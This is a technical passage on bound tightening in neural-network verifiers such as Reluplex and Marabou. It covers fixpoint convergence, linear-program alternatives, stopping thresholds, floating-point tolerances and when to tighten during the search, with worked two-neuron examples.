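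Belotti and colleagues prove that no finite number of rounds reaches the fixpoint if some variable starts with a range of values but has only a single value at the fixpoint, some solution lies strictly inside the starting bounds, and all the functions involved are smooth. For linear rows, the main idea is that as long as every bound lies strictly beyond the solution's value, a weighted sum of such bounds also does, so no bound can equal the solution's value.

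The requirement that a solution lie strictly inside the bounds is essential. In the earlier example p + q + r = 0, with all three variables in [0, 1], the only solution is in a corner, and tightening reaches it in a single round. The halving chain also has its solution in a corner but never ends, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition does not cover ReLUs, because max(0, b) has a kink at 0. Once u(b) falls to 0 or below, the rule sets u(f) to exactly 0, so a chain that determines a neuron's phase can end in one step. The condition is also not a practical test, because applying it requires knowing the fixpoint in advance.

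### How a pivot shortens the chain

The halving chain depends on the current tableau, and a different basis removes it. Pivoting b2 with x1 gives the row b1 = b2 + x2, as before. Pivoting b1 with x2 then gives

```
x2 = b1 − b2
x1 = 2·b1 − b2
```

In the branch with u(b1) = 0 and l(b2) = 0, both right-hand sides are at most 0. Applying each row once therefore sets u(x1) and u(x2) to 0, the limit that tightening with the original rows approaches but never reaches. Conversely, if a solver starts with these two rows and pivots to the original ones, tightening that would have finished after one application of each row goes on forever.

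The solver doesn't necessarily make the helpful pivots. In this branch the assignment of zeros violates no bound, so simplex does not pivot. In the contradictory branch with r = 1 and b2 ≥ δ, however, b2 starts at 0, which is too small, so the solver pivots it with x1 and obtains x1 = b2 + x2 and b1 = b2. Raising b2 to δ also raises b1 to δ, above its upper bound of 0. Since b2 is already at its lower bound, nothing in the row can correct this, and the solver closes the branch after one pivot instead of 500,001 rounds of tightening.

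Values of r just above 1 make the pivots numerically awkward. For general r the two rows become

```
x2 = (b1 − b2) / (r − 1)
x1 = (r·b1 − b2) / (r − 1)
```

With r = 1.01 the coefficients are about 100, and with r = 1.000001 they are about a million. Large coefficients magnify any rounding error in b1 and b2. Katz and colleagues follow standard practice and try to avoid pivots that invert extremely small numbers. A solver is therefore most likely to avoid the pivot that would end the chain when the weights make the chain longest.

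### Computing the fixpoint without rounds

For linear rows, the solver can also calculate the fixpoint directly. For a row, the condition that no rule improves a bound is a linear inequality between bounds. In the halving chain, the row for b1 requires u(x1) ≤ u(x2) and the row for b2 requires u(x2) ≤ u(x1)/2. Since we want the widest fixpoint, we look for the largest bounds that satisfy these conditions:

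```
maximise    u(x1) + u(x2)
subject to  u(x1) ≤ u(x2)
            u(x2) ≤ u(x1)/2
            0 ≤ u(x1) ≤ 1,  0 ≤ u(x2) ≤ 1
```

The first two conditions together give u(x1) ≤ u(x1)/2, so both bounds are 0. Belotti and colleagues prove that a linear program finds the limit of the rounds for any system of linear constraints whose fixpoint is not empty. The program's unknowns are the lower and upper bounds of all variables, and it maximises the sum of the ranges' widths. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming therefore find the limit even where the rounds never reach it.

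One linear program is enough to compute the fixpoint of tightening with the current rows. The bounds at this fixpoint can be looser than the tightest linear bounds, which need two linear programs per variable.

The restriction to non-empty fixpoints concerns contradictory systems. Among 16 random systems without a solution, the rounds detected a contradiction in 6 and the linear program in 5. In exact arithmetic, any bounds that satisfy all the inequalities form a fixpoint, and the rounds could never remove any part of it. The difference is therefore probably due to numerical tolerances.

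*Feasibility-based bounds tightening via fixed points* (Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues) compares repeated rounds of tightening with solving a linear program, using the linear constraints of 172 problems from a public library of optimisation problems. The rounds took 394 seconds in total and the linear programs took 9, excluding the time to construct them. Most of this difference has little to do with slow convergence, because one problem took 218 seconds and needed only two rounds. Only three problems showed clear signs of not converging, and they took 15, 29 and 321 rounds and about 80 seconds together. On 43% of the problems the rounds were faster than the linear program, and the final ranges were only about 2% wider in total.

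A later experiment measured the effect on a whole search. Belotti and colleagues modified Couenne, an optimisation solver that also divides its problem into a tree, and compared three versions on 415 problems that all of them solved within two hours:

| Tightening at the nodes of the tree | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|
| up to five rounds at every node | 72,095 |
| the linear program at every node, no rounds | 50,074 |
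| up to three rounds at every node, the linear program at every fifth | 44,880 |

The mixed version ran the linear program below the root only if it had succeeded there. It had the best total, but on problems with linear constraints and integer variables it took 25,592 seconds, against 17,016 for rounds alone. Nine years later, Sofranac and colleagues still judged rounds with a tolerance to be the most effective method in most cases, given the trade-off between the quality of the bounds and the time they take. These figures all come from general optimisation problems, so they may not carry over to neural networks.

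Wu and colleagues report that preprocessing in the verifier Marabou repeatedly tightens bounds over all constraints, and that this could become a bottleneck in version 1.0. A better data structure made it about 60 times faster. They do not report how many rounds it takes, so it is unclear whether long chains of tightenings contributed to the bottleneck.

The linear program can include a ReLU directly only if its phase is known, as in the branch with both splits. If the phase is unknown, u(f) must be at most the larger of 0 and u(b), which is an either-or condition that a linear program cannot express.

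Bordeaux and colleagues study how hard it is to compute the fixpoint for several kinds of constraint. If the variables are integers and every new bound is rounded to an integer, deciding whether a non-empty fixpoint exists is NP-complete, even when each constraint is a linear inequality in only two variables.

Their proof uses constraints of the form a·x − b·y ≥ c with non-negative a and b. At a fixpoint, the upper bounds must satisfy a·u(x) − b·u(y) ≥ c, which is the original constraint, so the upper bounds are themselves a solution. Finding a fixpoint is therefore as hard as solving the system in whole numbers, which was already known to be NP-complete. The two constraints in the halving chain, x2 − x1 ≥ 0 and x1 − 2·x2 ≥ 0, have the same form.

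The difficulty comes from rounding to whole numbers. Without rounding, one linear program decides the question, which agrees with Belotti and colleagues. The same holds for whole-number variables if all coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, because every new bound is then a whole number and needs no rounding. The example with x < y and y < x has only such coefficients, so its 10⁸ iterations are avoidable.

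A verifier's variables are real numbers, so the NP-completeness result does not apply to its rows. Bordeaux and colleagues have another result that is closer to neural networks, for linear constraints with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 combined with constraints of the form z = max(x, y). A polynomial-time method for computing this fixpoint would also solve the Max-Atom problem, for which no such method was known at the time. Their argument needs the maximum of two variables, whereas a ReLU takes the maximum of one variable and 0, so the argument does not establish how hard the fixpoint is to compute for a ReLU network with undetermined phases.

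### What rounding does to an endless chain

In floating-point arithmetic, tightening always stops eventually, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Each round that changes anything tightens some bound by at least one representable number, and the solver never loosens a bound. For n variables with at most d possible values each, Bordeaux and colleagues derive a limit of n·d rounds. They trace this kind of analysis to Lhomme, who in 1993 considered real-valued constraints with finite precision.

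The limit guarantees termination but is far too large to be useful, since double precision, the usual 64-bit format, has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ numbers between 0 and 1. Actual chains are usually much shorter. The halving chain runs down to 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, the smallest positive number in the format. The next halving gives 0 if the solver rounds to the nearest number, and no change if it rounds upper bounds up, so the chain ends after about 1,075 rounds either way. With r = 1.01, it takes about 74,000 rounds. These chains are so long because floating-point numbers lie extremely close together near 0. The numbers are farther apart near 0.5, so a chain that halves its distance from 0.5 ends after about 50 rounds.

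Rounding can also end a chain too early. In the constant-step example with δ = 10⁻¹⁷, subtracting δ from 1 gives 1 again in double precision, so the upper bounds never move. The lower bounds rise only to 0.125, where adding δ no longer changes them. Tightening then stops because no rule improves any bound, even though the two rows contradict each other. As with any early stop, the bounds are still valid.

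Errors in the coefficients are more serious. Suppose that two rows should give r = 1, but earlier pivots have left r = 1 + 2⁻⁵², the next larger number in double precision. The correct fixpoint is [0, 1], but the fixpoint of the stored rows is the single point 0. Each round now lowers the upper bounds by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and removes true solutions. After a million rounds, the bounds are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ too low. Further tightening here takes time and makes the bounds less reliable.

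The solver doesn't have to reach the fixpoint to finish its search. Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex can always reach an answer using only case splits and simplex steps, without deriving any bounds. The limit on repairs described earlier also guarantees termination without derived bounds. A solver can therefore stop tightening at any point and keep this guarantee, but if it waits for saturation in exact arithmetic, it may never reach its next split.

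## When to stop: improvement thresholds and limits on rounds

A solver that can't tighten bounds all the way to the fixpoint needs a rule for when to stop. The rule can use only the current bounds, their latest changes and the number of rounds so far. According to Sofranac and colleagues, solvers for mixed-integer programs almost always stop tightening before the fixpoint.

### Four rules

Suppose a tightening step would change a bound of x from v to v′, and let d = |v′ − v| be the improvement.

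- Absolute threshold τ: the improvement counts if d > τ.
- Relative threshold ρ: the improvement counts if d > ρ·(u(x) − l(x)), where u(x) − l(x) is the current width of the range. Another version compares d with the old value of the bound and requires d > ρ·|v|.
- Round limit K: the solver ends the call after K rounds, however large the improvements are.
- Phase rule: the solver ends the call after a round that fixes no further ReLU phase.

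With a threshold, the solver stops after a round in which no improvement meets the threshold. It can either discard smaller improvements or store them without letting them trigger another round.

Whether a solver stores improvements smaller than the threshold can determine whether it finds a contradiction. In the earlier branch with r = 2 and the property y ≥ 10⁻⁶, the lower bounds rise in steps that start at 10⁻⁶ and double each time, until they meet the upper bounds in round 10. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, a solver that stores small improvements still finds this contradiction, because the falling upper bounds keep the rounds going. If the solver discards them instead, it never makes the first step of 10⁻⁶ or the larger steps that follow from it, and it stops after 16 rounds without a contradiction.

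Refusing small improvements also makes the result depend on the order of the steps. Suppose τ = 0.01 and some row implies the lower bound l(x) = 0.015. The solver accepts this bound if the old one is 0, but keeps an old bound of 0.008 because the gain is only 0.007. The tighter starting bound leads to the looser result, so tightening with a threshold is not monotone, and the earlier argument that every order reaches the same fixpoint fails.

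### The rules on three chains

Three chains from the two-neuron network make good test cases: the halving chain (r = 2), the 1-per-cent chain (r = 1.01), whose upper bounds fall by about 1% per round, and the constant-step chain (r = 1, with y ≥ 10⁻⁶). All of them occur in the branch where the first neuron is inactive and the second active. The table gives the number of rounds that change a bound and the width that remains, for a solver that refuses small improvements:

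| Rule | Halving | 1 per cent | Constant step |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute threshold 0.01 | 6 rounds, 0.016 | 0 rounds, 1 | 0 rounds, 1 |
| absolute threshold 10⁻⁷ | 23 rounds, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,157 rounds, 10⁻⁵ | contradiction in round 500,001 |
| 5% of the width | never stops | 0 rounds, 1 | 0 rounds, 1 |
| 5% of the old value | never stops | 0 rounds, 1 | 20 rounds, 0.99998 |
| limit of 10 rounds | 10 rounds, 0.00098 | 10 rounds, 0.905 | 10 rounds, 0.99998 |
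| no further phase fixed | 1 round, 0.5 | 1 round, 0.99 | 1 round, 0.999998 |

The relative threshold does badly on the first two chains because it measures how fast the bounds are moving, which is a poor guide to how far they still have to go. Every round of the halving chain improves a bound by 50%, so the solver continues until rounding ends the chain, long after the bounds are tight enough for any practical purpose. The 1-per-cent chain has the same limit, 0, but its first improvement is below 5%, so the solver stops at once with both upper bounds still at 1.

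Sofranac and colleagues write that a threshold on the relative size of the improvements makes tightening end in finite time, though not in polynomial time. In exact arithmetic, the claim of finite time holds if improvements are measured relative to the width at the start of the call, because the threshold then amounts to an absolute one for each variable. If they are measured relative to the current width or the current value, the halving chain is a counterexample.

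Under an absolute threshold τ, every improvement the solver accepts narrows a variable's range by more than τ, so a range that starts with width w can be tightened fewer than w/τ times before it is empty. This guarantee is weak, because for an input of width 1 and τ = 10⁻⁷ it allows nearly ten million changes, and the constant-step chain makes a million of them.

With an absolute threshold τ, the remaining error can also be much larger than τ. In a loop with gain g < 1, a bound at distance D from its limit moves by (1 − g)·D on the next trip. The solver stops once this movement is at most τ, but D can then be as large as τ/(1 − g), which is 2τ for the halving chain and 101τ for the 1-per-cent chain. How strict the threshold is also depends on units, since 0.01 is coarse for an input scaled to [0, 1] and very fine for one that ranges over thousands.

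When improvement is measured relative to the old value, the result depends on where zero lies. The lower bounds in the constant-step chain start at 0, so their first improvement is infinitely large in relative terms. The next steps are improvements of 100%, 50% and 33%, and the solver goes on for 20 rounds that raise the lower bounds by a total of 0.00002.

A round limit makes the running time predictable but applies regardless of what the rounds achieve. In the original query with y ≥ 0.5, tightening found the contradiction in round 2, 5 or 7, depending on the order of the constraints and on when new bounds took effect. With a limit of five rounds, it would find the contradiction in two of these three schedules. Limits of that size are common in general optimisation. Couenne ran up to three or five rounds per node in the experiments described earlier, and the Octeract solver's *FBBT MAX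 ITERATIONS* setting defaults to 5.

Octeract also has a "volume improvement factor" for its iterations, with a default of 0.999. If this means that each iteration must reduce the volume of the box of remaining values to 99.9% or less of its previous volume, the solver would continue after much smaller improvements than a 5% threshold allows. One round of the 1-per-cent chain reduces the volume over the two inputs to about 98%, so the solver would continue. It would still stop at once on the constant-step chain. In a large network, even smaller reductions in each variable could keep the solver going, because they multiply. If a thousand variables each lose a millionth of their width, the volume falls by about 0.1%.

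A solver could also count how many bounds change in a round and stop when the number drops. This fails on all three chains because their rounds keep changing the same bounds, so the number doesn't drop.

### Small improvements that fix a phase

In a ReLU network, the size of a bound improvement is a poor guide to its value. Suppose a neuron's input b has bounds l(b) = −0.001 and u(b) = 10, and a tableau row implies l(b) = 0. The improvement of 0.001 is below an absolute threshold of 0.01 and is only 0.01% of the interval's width, but it fixes the neuron as active and avoids a case split. Lowering u(b) from 10 to 6 would pass either an absolute or a relative threshold, but it would leave the neuron's phase undecided.

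Some optimisation solvers make exceptions that help here. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2021) describes the rule that SCIP, a solver for integer and non-linear programs, applies when it propagates bounds backwards through a constraint. A new bound counts if it is a relative improvement of at least 5%, leaves the variable with a single value, or moves to or beyond zero. The rule isn't specific to ReLUs, but a bound on b that meets the last condition decides the ReLU's phase. The exceptions don't help with the chains, because the halving chain still passes the 5% test in every round and the 1-per-cent chain still fails it in the first.

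Infinite bounds also need an exception, because relative improvement is meaningless when the width is infinite. According to Sofranac and colleagues, solvers usually continue after a round that makes an infinite bound finite.

Wide layers create a different problem because many small improvements can add up. Suppose a neuron sums 100 inputs, and tightening could lower each input's upper bound by 0.009. With a threshold of 0.01, the solver discards all of these improvements, and the neuron's own upper bound stays 0.9 higher than necessary, which may be enough to leave its phase undecided.

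The phase rule avoids spending rounds on bounds that don't affect any phase. In the halving and 1-per-cent chains it stops after one round, which is sensible, because both phases are already fixed and the assignment of zeros is a solution. Its weakness is that a phase may become fixed only after several rounds of preparation. The original query shows this if we process its constraints in the slow order, from the first ReLU to the row for y:

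| Round | New information | Phase fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f2 ≥ 0.5, f1 ≤ 0.5 | second neuron active |
| 2 | b2 ≥ 0.5, b1 ≤ 0.5 | none |
| 3 | x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.25 | none |
| 4 | b1 ≥ 0.25 | first neuron active |
| 5 | b1 ≥ 0.375, b1 ≤ 0.25 | contradiction |

The solver stops after round 2, with the first neuron still undetermined. In the fast order, round 1 fixes both neurons and round 2 gives the contradiction, so the same rule works well.

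### What an early stop costs

To see the cost in detail, return to the halving chain and add the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 0.01. The branch now has no solution, because its other constraints allow only x1 = x2 = 0. In the tableau, the new constraint is a row s = x1 + x2 with l(s) = 0.01. If each round processes the rows for b2, b1 and s in this order, the bounds develop as follows:

| Round | u(x1) and u(x2) | l(x1) and l(x2) |
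|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0022 |

For six rounds the new row has no effect on the inputs. In round 7 the upper bounds fall below 0.01, and since the inputs must add up to at least 0.01, each must be at least 0.0022. In round 8 the row for b2 gives u(x2) = 0.0039 and l(x1) = 0.0044. The row for b1 then lowers u(x1) to 0.0039, below its lower bound, which is a contradiction. If the row for b1 comes before the row for b2, the contradiction appears in round 9.

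With an absolute threshold of 0.01, the solver never gets this far. The improvement in round 7 would be 0.0078, so the bounds stay at 0.0156 after six rounds. The simplex method then has to find the contradiction. The assignment of zeros violates only l(s), so the solver pivots s with x1 and raises s to 0.01. This also raises b1 to 0.01, above its upper bound of 0, and the solver pivots b1 with x2 to correct it. The rows are now

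```
x1 = 0.5·s + 0.5·b1
x2 = 0.5·s − 0.5·b1
b2 = 1.5·b1 − 0.5·s
```

With s = 0.01 and b1 = 0, the last row gives b2 = −0.005, but b2 must be at least 0. To raise b2, the solver would have to raise b1 or lower s, and both are already at their bounds, so it closes the branch after two pivots.

Stopping early has almost no downside here. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.00001 adds ten rounds of tightening, but simplex still needs two pivots. In a large tableau, however, a pivot takes much more work than tightening with a single row, because it rewrites every row that contains the incoming variable.

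Stopping bound tightening early doesn't change the verdict, because the bounds are valid whenever tightening stops and simplex doesn't need them to be tight. Katz and colleagues recall that, from any starting configuration, some sequence of simplex steps leads to a correct answer. The solver still has to choose its pivots so that it doesn't cycle through the same configurations.

In *An Incremental Simplex Algorithm with Unsatisfiable Core Generation*, Marić, Spasić and Thiemann (2025) use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove the total correctness of the incremental version of simplex found in most SMT solvers, meaning that it always terminates with the right answer. SMT solvers are logic solvers that, like Marabou, combine case splits with a method for one kind of constraint. The proof covers the algorithm and their own implementation of it, but doesn't extend to another solver's floating-point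 code.

Stopping early while a phase is still open can lead to an avoidable case split. In the slow order above, the phase rule stops tightening after round 2, although three more rounds would have refuted the query. If the solver then splits on the first neuron, it has to refute two branches. In a large network, this is the more serious drawback.

Looser bounds also weaken the linear relaxation of an undetermined ReLU, which confines (b, f) to a triangle with area −l(b)·u(b)/2. If l(b) and u(b) are each 1% further from zero than necessary, the triangle is about 2% larger. This loosening grows gradually with the distance from the fixpoint, whereas missing a phase adds a whole split. Marabou's default search procedure, DeepSoI, minimises its cost function over such a relaxation, so looser bounds affect it through both the relaxation and missed phases.

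A solver can also use the way a call ended to decide what to do next. According to a comment in Couenne's source code (Belotti, 2010, *FixPointGenCuts.cpp*), whether the solver runs the linear program for the fixpoint depends on how the latest call of ordinary tightening ended. This is sensible because the linear program has nothing to add after saturation, but if the rounds were still improving the bounds when they hit a limit, it may reach in one step the bounds that more rounds would approach slowly.

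### What Marabou does by default

Marabou's default bound tightening mostly avoids the need for a stopping rule. It uses DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the neurons of earlier layers. Like any forward propagation, DeepPoly has no loops, so it ends after the last layer without a threshold.

In preprocessing, by contrast, the repeated tightening covers all constraints, and the rows and ReLU pairs together can form loops, so the choice of stopping rule matters. As Wu and colleagues describe it, this pass helps mainly by removing ReLUs whose phase becomes fixed, merging variables that turn out to be equal and eliminating those that turn out to be constant.

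In the halving chain, both inputs are constant, but their ranges still have positive width after any finite number of exact rounds. A preprocessor recognises the inputs as constant only if it accepts a sufficiently narrow range as a single value.

Marabou's documentation recommends using the commercial optimiser Gurobi instead of the built-in simplex engine for the work that remains after tightening. A fast linear solver reduces the time lost by stopping tightening early, as long as the remaining contradiction follows from the linear constraints alone.

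### How often larger improvements follow small ones

Every threshold relies on the assumption that small improvements will not lead to larger ones. Belotti and colleagues pointed out that nothing guarantees this, and Sofranac and colleagues tested how often the assumption fails. They call the effect premature stalling. Progress becomes very slow and later speeds up again, so a solver with a threshold may stop just before the larger improvements.

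To detect it, they first needed a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the program. For an upper bound, it is

```
progress = (start − current) / (start − fixpoint)
```

and similarly for a lower bound. Each bound that changes contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the sum, scaled to run from 0 to 100, is the progress of the whole run. Both inputs of the halving chain give 50 after one round, 75 after two and 87.5 after three.

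Bounds that start out infinite need a substitute for the starting value. The first finite value depends on the order of the constraints, so Sofranac and colleagues instead calculate a reference value at least as loose as any finite bound that some order could produce. They measure the change from infinite to finite separately, as the share of initially infinite bounds that have become finite.

The measure requires the fixpoint, so a solver can't use it to decide when to stop. It serves to examine a run afterwards. Sofranac and colleagues scale the running time to 0–100 too, and define premature stalling at a round by three conditions:

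- No infinite bound becomes finite in that round.
- The rate of progress at the end of the round is below p. For example, p = 0.1 means 1% of the progress in 10% of the time.
- At some later point, the rate increases with an acceleration of more than q.

They applied this to MIPLIB 2017, a standard library of mixed-integer test problems, and ran tightening to the fixpoint with a limit of 100 rounds. Only two problems reached the limit. For the 432 problems with at least one improvement of a finite bound, they counted the stalls of an ordinary sequential program and of a parallel one on a graphics processor:

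| What counts as a stall | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| any acceleration, whatever the rate before it | 48 | 44 |
| rate below 0.1, then any acceleration | 14 | 18 |
| rate below 0.1, then acceleration above 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| rate below 0.1, then acceleration above 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| rate below 0.5, then acceleration above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| rate below 0.5, then acceleration above 2 | 0 | 0 |

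In the sequential program, progress sped up at some point on only 48 problems. The acceleration followed a slow stretch on 14 of these and was pronounced on one. Sofranac and colleagues conclude that premature stalling is rare in practice and that stopping rules based on recent progress are reasonable.

These are integer programs, not neural networks, and none contains an explicit ReLU pair. The measure also gives every bound the same weight. In a network with thousands of bounds, the total hardly changes when a single bound jumps past zero after a long stall, although that jump may save a case split. A study of verifiers would also have to count fixed ReLU phases.

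The definition also leaves out chains that are slow throughout. Progress in the 1% chain slows steadily and never speeds up, so it doesn't count as a stall, but a 5% threshold loses all of that progress. The low counts are good evidence that slow progress seldom speeds up again, but they don't measure how much improvement a threshold loses by stopping while progress is slow.

A threshold that suits one program may not suit another. Sofranac and colleagues report, from earlier work, that the parallel program makes smaller improvements on average than the sequential one, even though it reaches the fixpoint sooner. The stopping point also affects how much faster one program appears than another. For finite bounds, the parallel program was about 4.9 times as fast when both ran to the fixpoint, but about 7.8 times as fast when both stopped halfway.

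### Improvements close to the rounding error

A solver should reject very small improvements even when time is no concern, because they may be only rounding error. In double precision, each operation has a relative error of up to 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. For a row with n terms, the error in the sum can reach roughly n times this value, multiplied by the sum of the terms' absolute values. With 300 terms of size 1, that is about 10⁻¹¹. The actual error is usually smaller because the errors partly cancel.

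Small coefficients magnify the error, because the solver tightens a variable in a row by dividing by that variable's coefficient. With a coefficient of 10⁻⁶, an error of 10⁻¹¹ becomes 10⁻⁵, so an apparent improvement of 10⁻⁶ is worthless. The solver can skip variables with very small coefficients or require a larger improvement for them.

Accepting an improvement of this size barely tightens the bound and may cut off a true solution. Repeating it makes the error worse, as in the earlier example where rounding had turned r = 1 into 1 + 2⁻⁵². In that example, a threshold of 10⁻⁹ prevents even the first incorrect tightening.

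An ideal threshold would reject every false improvement and accept every true one. Such a threshold exists for a related test inside the simplex method. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) considers how to decide from an inexact calculation whether a number is positive. The test is reliable if the error is at most τ and every truly positive value is larger than 2τ, because a true zero then never appears larger than τ and a positive value always does. In simplex, the numbers being tested depend only on the matrix and the basis. There are finitely many bases, so there is a smallest positive value, and a sufficiently precise calculation can satisfy both conditions.

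Repeated tightening has no smallest possible improvement. In the halving chain, the improvements are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so any positive threshold eventually rejects real improvements, whatever the precision. This is acceptable because these improvements matter little and rejecting them is always safe.

Even a bound that passes the threshold may be unsafe. It could improve on the old bound by 0.1 and still be too tight by 10⁻¹¹. To allow for this, the solver can loosen every derived bound by a margin η at least as large as the possible error. The margin also ends the chains early. In the halving chain, u(x1) now approaches 4η instead of 0, and in the 1-per-cent chain it approaches 202η, because the margins add up on each trip around the loop.

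The check for contradictory bounds needs its own tolerance. For example, if a row x = y + z has y fixed at 0.1, z fixed at 0.2 and u(x) = 0.3, the sum in double precision is 0.30000000000000004, so a solver that compares the numbers directly finds l(x) > u(x) and wrongly closes the branch. The tightening code in Pyomo, a Python package for optimisation models, therefore declares a constraint infeasible only if its computed bounds violate it by more than a set tolerance. It also uses this tolerance in some interval calculations so that rounding errors don't remove feasible points. Octeract, whose documentation calls constraint propagation "numerically unsafe by nature", has a setting with a similar purpose, *cp number comparison tolerance*, which defaults to 10⁻⁶.

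Deleting a constraint requires the same caution. Before SCIP discards a constraint as redundant, it widens the bounds of all unfixed variables by its feasibility tolerance. Otherwise, a solution that slightly exceeds those bounds could violate the deleted constraint and fail the final check against the original problem. A verifier faces a similar risk when it replaces a ReLU with a linear equation because l(b) is barely above zero.

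Tolerances can also hide real contradictions. In the branch with x1 + x2 ≥ 0.01, simplex ended with b2 = −0.005, far outside any usual tolerance. If we replace 0.01 with 10⁻⁶, it ends with b2 = −5 × 10⁻⁷. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts this as b2 ≥ 0 and reports a solution, although the branch has none. Running the network on the reported input exposes the error, because the second neuron is inactive.

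## When tightening is run during the search

A verifier can tighten bounds before the search, after each pivot, at regular intervals, after each case split, and whenever it reaches a new search state. Tightening again is worthwhile only if a bound, a row or a phase has changed since the last time.

The time a call takes depends mainly on how many rows the solver reads and how long they are. To tighten the basic variable of a row, the solver goes through the row's entries once. Solving the row for its other variables adds little time, because the solver can compute the whole sum once and then remove one term at a time. A ReLU pair needs only a few comparisons.

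Each ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, for a total of 300 ReLUs and 13,000 weights. Katz and colleagues encode such a network with 305 rows, one for each hidden neuron and each output, and 610 non-basic variables. The original rows contain at most about 50 weights, but pivots substitute rows into one another, so a row can grow to 610 entries.

| Trigger | What the solver reads | Size for an ACAS Xu network | What is new |
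|---|---|---|---|
| preprocessing | all original equations and ReLU pairs | 13,000 weights per round | the input region and the property |
| pivot | the row of the variable that has just become basic | up to 610 entries | this row |
| periodic sweep | all current rows | up to 186,000 entries | everything that has changed since the last sweep |
| case split | the original rows that contain the neuron's b or f | up to about 2,600 entries | one or two bounds |
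| new search state | the whole network, layer by layer | about 3 million multiplications with DeepPoly | all splits made so far |

### Before the search

Bound tightening has the most new information to use during preprocessing. The hidden variables may still have infinite bounds, and the solver has not yet used the property. The rows are also at their shortest, because no pivot has combined them yet. The solver does this work once per query, and the resulting bounds hold in every search state. It permanently removes any ReLU whose phase becomes fixed during preprocessing, whereas a phase fixed later holds only in one part of the search tree.

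Tightening alone refutes the two-neuron query with the property y ≥ 0.5, so the solver never gets past this point. To illustrate the later triggers, we weaken the property to y ≥ 0.2. The query is still unsatisfiable, since y is never above 0, but tightening alone no longer refutes it. From y ≥ 0.2 and f1 ≥ 0, the solver obtains f2 ≥ 0.2, so the second neuron is active and b2 ≥ 0.2. The row for b2 then gives x1 ≥ 0.2 and x2 ≤ 0.4. This leaves b1 between −0.2 and 0.8, and another round changes nothing, so the first neuron's phase is still open after preprocessing.

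Even a pass that runs only once can be a bottleneck, as it was in Marabou 1.0. The 60-fold speed-up that Wu and colleagues report for version 2.0 probably matters most for queries that need little search, where preprocessing takes a large share of the time.

### After each pivot

A pivot changes no bounds, but it produces rows that the solver has not yet used. After every pivot, Reluplex tightens the bounds of the entering variable, which has just become basic. This suits its two tightening rules, which could not improve the variable's bounds while it was non-basic.

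Reading one row adds little work to a pivot. But Katz and colleagues note that a large network can require millions of pivots, so reading even a few more rows per pivot would add up.

The restriction to one row can miss something. Take the two-neuron query with y ≥ 0.2 after preprocessing, and include Marabou's auxiliary variables a1 = f1 − b1 and a2 = f2 − b2. Since the second neuron is active, a2 must be 0. Simplex starts with x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0, f1 = 0 and f2 = 0.2. This makes a1 equal to −0.2, below its lower bound of 0, so the solver pivots a1 with f1. Now y is too small, and the solver pivots y with f2. Two of the resulting rows are

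```
f2 = y + a1 + x1 − x2
a2 = y + a1 + x2
```

The entering variable is f2, and its row gives no better bounds. The row for a2 gives a2 ≥ 0.2, which contradicts a2 = 0. A solver that tightens only the entering variable doesn't find this contradiction by tightening. Simplex still detects infeasibility at this row, because a2 is too large and the three variables on the right are already at their lower bounds. The query is therefore refuted without a case split.

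Tightening after a pivot is more useful when a row fixes a phase but causes no contradiction. Suppose the second neuron is active, so b2 ≥ 0, and there is no property on y. The row b1 = b2 + x2 then implies that the first neuron is active too. Simplex alone does not establish this, because it stops as soon as it has an assignment within the bounds.

### Periodic sweeps of all rows

Reluplex processes the remaining rows in a more thorough pass over the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. Each pass can use every row that has changed since the last one and every bound derived in the meantime, including those from case splits.

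The long interval between sweeps keeps the added work small. If we take "a few thousand" to mean 3,000, a sweep over 305 rows adds about one row for every ten pivots, whereas tightening the entering variable adds one row for every pivot. Sweeping after every pivot would add 305 rows per pivot.

These figures include only the work of reading rows. Marabou's simplex engine stores the equations in an implicit matrix form and must calculate each current row before using it. Simplex needs some of these rows for its own steps anyway, but a sweep needs all of them, so counting entries underestimates the computation a sweep requires.

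Sweeps are also more prone to rounding errors than preprocessing, because they use rows that have gone through many pivots. A sweep just after Reluplex's regular check of the rounding error would use the most reliable rows available. Katz and colleagues chose the intervals between sweeps heuristically and do not say whether they coordinated sweeps with these checks.

Their schedule tightens bounds more frequently than those of general SMT solvers, which often do so only sparingly, as Katz and colleagues note, citing Tim King's 2014 thesis. In a purely linear problem, simplex reaches the same result with or without the tighter bound, so tightening can at best reduce the number of pivots. When the problem includes a neural network, tightening can also reduce the number of case splits.

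The evidence for this benefit is the earlier observation that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs is often enough for tightening to settle the rest. This was not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much the sweeps contributed, how much tightening after pivots contributed, or how many ReLUs simplex would have satisfied without either.

### After a case split

Unlike a pivot, a split adds information that doesn't follow from the existing constraints. At first, the solver can derive new bounds only from constraints that contain the neuron's b or f. In a fully connected network with layers of 50 neurons, b appears in one original equation and f in the 50 equations of the next layer. The solver can start with these 51 rows and read others only when one of their variables gets a better bound. After many pivots, b and f may appear in far more rows, so the solver can skip fewer rows.

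The two-neuron query, still with y ≥ 0.2, shows the effect of delaying tightening. Suppose the solver starts the search without tightening and splits on the first neuron.

In the inactive branch, u(b1) = 0. If the solver tightens immediately, the property again gives b2 ≥ 0.2, x1 ≥ 0.2 and x2 ≤ 0.4. Since b1 = x1 − x2 is at most 0, x1 is at most 0.4 and x2 is at least 0.2. The row for b2 then gives b2 ≤ 0.4 − 2 · 0.2 = 0, which contradicts b2 ≥ 0.2, so the solver closes the branch.

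In the active branch, immediate tightening fixes the second neuron as active but finds no contradiction. Simplex then finds a contradiction after the same two pivots as before, and no second split is needed.

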